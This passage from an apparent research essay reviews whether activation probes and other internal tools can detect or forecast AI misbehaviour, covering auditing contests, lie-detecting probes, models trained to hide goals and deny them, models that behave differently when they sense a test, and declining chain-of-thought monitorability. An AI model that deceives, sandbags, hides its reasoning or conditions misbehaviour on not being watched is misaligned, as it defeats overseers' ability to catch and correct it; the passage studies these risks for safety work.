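Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find internally, because the training that plants them changes a small and recognisable part of the activations. If internal tools do poorly at finding them, there is little reason to expect the tools to do better with traits that a model picked up by accident.

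Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 contest by Samuel Marks and others in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another contest, by Jordan Taylor and others, behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The contests involved too few teams to establish how much each kind of access contributed.

All these audits look for a trait the model already has. Knowing the trait would help a forecaster, but they would still have to estimate how often it will show up in use.

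### Probes that catch lies

The most favourable results for internal access come from probes, small classifiers that score a model's activations for a property such as whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier. They tested the probes on AI agents whose instructions included a secret side task. After each of an agent's actions, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

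On two sets of agent tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read a record of the agent's actions. The difference was larger when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of acceptable steps. At that limit, one kind of probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the main comparison model, Kimi K3. The probes also took far less compute to run.

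The training conversations were mostly simple and artificial, so this is strong evidence that a probe can work on new kinds of input. Earlier probes often failed to do this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies about known facts, which is worse than guessing.

But the rival monitors were weaker than they could have been, partly because they saw the agent's actions without its reasoning text. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because they expect reasoning text to become less useful, so their results apply more to a possible future than to the best monitoring available now. The researchers also couldn't make full use of several leading commercial models as monitors, because the providers' systems blocked too many requests.

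A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be true of one model and false of another, so the words alone don't show whether it is true. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of the eight models, and 0.63 on the worst. The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had told the truth, and compared the probabilities it gave to the replies "Yes" and "No". This did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The model's outputs therefore did contain the information, but it was in the token probabilities, which don't appear in the final text.

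One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users on the free tier. When it denied favouring Bird Labs to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies, with false alarms on 2% of honest denials. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when talking to a free user.

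This matters for forecasting because a model's weights always contain the hidden behaviour, but its activations on a particular input may not. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no signs of a test, a probe used during a test might find nothing, as happened with the free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using probes for ambitious pre-release audits.

### Predicting an answer before the model gives it

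In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model was about to do, whereas a lie detector judges a statement the model has already made. They studied four models that reason in writing and six behaviours, including refusing a request, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and counted how often the behaviour followed. They then trained a probe to predict this rate from the model's activations at the cut.

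The probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. Its estimates of the rate were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for the three behaviours above, and by 20 to 30 points for multiple-choice questions about topics such as wealth and survival.

These are real forecasts, although they extend only to the end of one response. The probe clearly beat random guesses and a constant guess of the average rate. Neither comparison shows how much the activations add beyond what is in the text, because another model might have predicted the ending equally well by reading the reasoning up to the cut.

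The same experiment also found that probes trained to recognise a behaviour in finished answers were much worse at predicting it, especially early in the reasoning, so a probe's success at detecting lies is not evidence that it can forecast them. Small, random differences in wording also sometimes had large effects. In one example, the model went on to comply with a request 70% of the time if its reasoning began with "Okay" and 40% of the time if it began with "Alright". No probe can determine which word it will be before the software samples it.

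*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) tests a forecast made a little earlier, just before the first word of the answer. It describes a method that predicts the activations a model will have while answering, and reports that these predicted activations still carry some information about behaviours such as deception. The test used held-out prompts, but the behaviour being predicted was again in the model's next answer.

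*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes probes that predict a property of the current run from forecasts of what would happen if someone ran the model again or changed the input. Most of the successes with probes concern the current run, but a developer who wants to know how a model will behave next month needs a forecast.

The same is true of developers' internal checks. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test, which helps to decide how far to trust the result. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, which aims to catch misconduct in time to intervene. To show that such measurements improve forecasts, a developer would have to predict a rate of misbehaviour before release, once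 with the measurements and once without, and compare both predictions with the rate observed after release. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations already provides a method for making the prediction without internal measurements.

### Reasoning text as a rival

Reasoning text falls between behaviour and internal states, because a tester can read it without access to the model's weights but may find a plan in it before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Internal methods should therefore be compared with a monitor that reads the reasoning, and credited with an improvement only if they outperform it.

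It may soon become easier for internal access to outperform monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow people to catch a model doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two likely causes. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their working, and training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring through reasoning text will get harder as models become more intelligent.

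In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, a released model, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *astra is hard to monitor*, a critical blog post, quotes this finding.

If this continues, internal methods could outperform behavioural ones in fair comparisons without getting any better, because the best behavioural method would have got worse. A developer would then have more reason to use internal methods, but its forecasts might still be less accurate than they are today.

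### When the fault is rare

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one model in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 models, 100 are bad and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The probability that a flagged model is bad is therefore

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}=\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 9\%$$

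The table shows how much this depends on the base rate. The last column gives the R² of the best forecast based on the detector's verdict.

| Share of models that are bad | Flagged models that are bad | Unflagged models that are bad | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.6% | 0.85 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.05% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.005% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0005% | 0.009 |

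The detector is equally good in every row. With a base rate of one in 1,000, its R² is lower than the 0.19 that the best team achieved for children's grades, which are hard to predict. Its AUROC would be the same in every row, so a developer can't tell from a high AUROC alone what share of the alarms are correct.

A flag can be useful even when it is probably wrong. It raises the probability that a model is bad from 0.1% to 9%, which is a good reason to look more closely. If a second detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 90% of the models that both flag are bad, although requiring both flags would miss roughly one bad model in ten. Two probes that use the same activations probably share many of their mistakes, so a different kind of second check would be better, such as a behavioural test of whatever the probe suggested.

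Base rates can be even lower for monitors that check single actions. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are sabotage, a detector with the same accuracy would catch nine or ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. This is one reason to first run a probe that needs little compute and then have a slower, more careful reviewer examine what it flags, which is the order OpenAI uses.

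All these figures also assume that someone knows the detector's error rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% threshold with the innocent steps from the same test, so the false-alarm rate could differ on new tasks, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. A developer can collect plenty of innocent examples to measure this rate for single actions, but measuring it for whole models is much harder. If a detector flagged none of 300 good models, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would still be 1%, and a developer is unlikely to have 300 unrelated models that it knows to be good.
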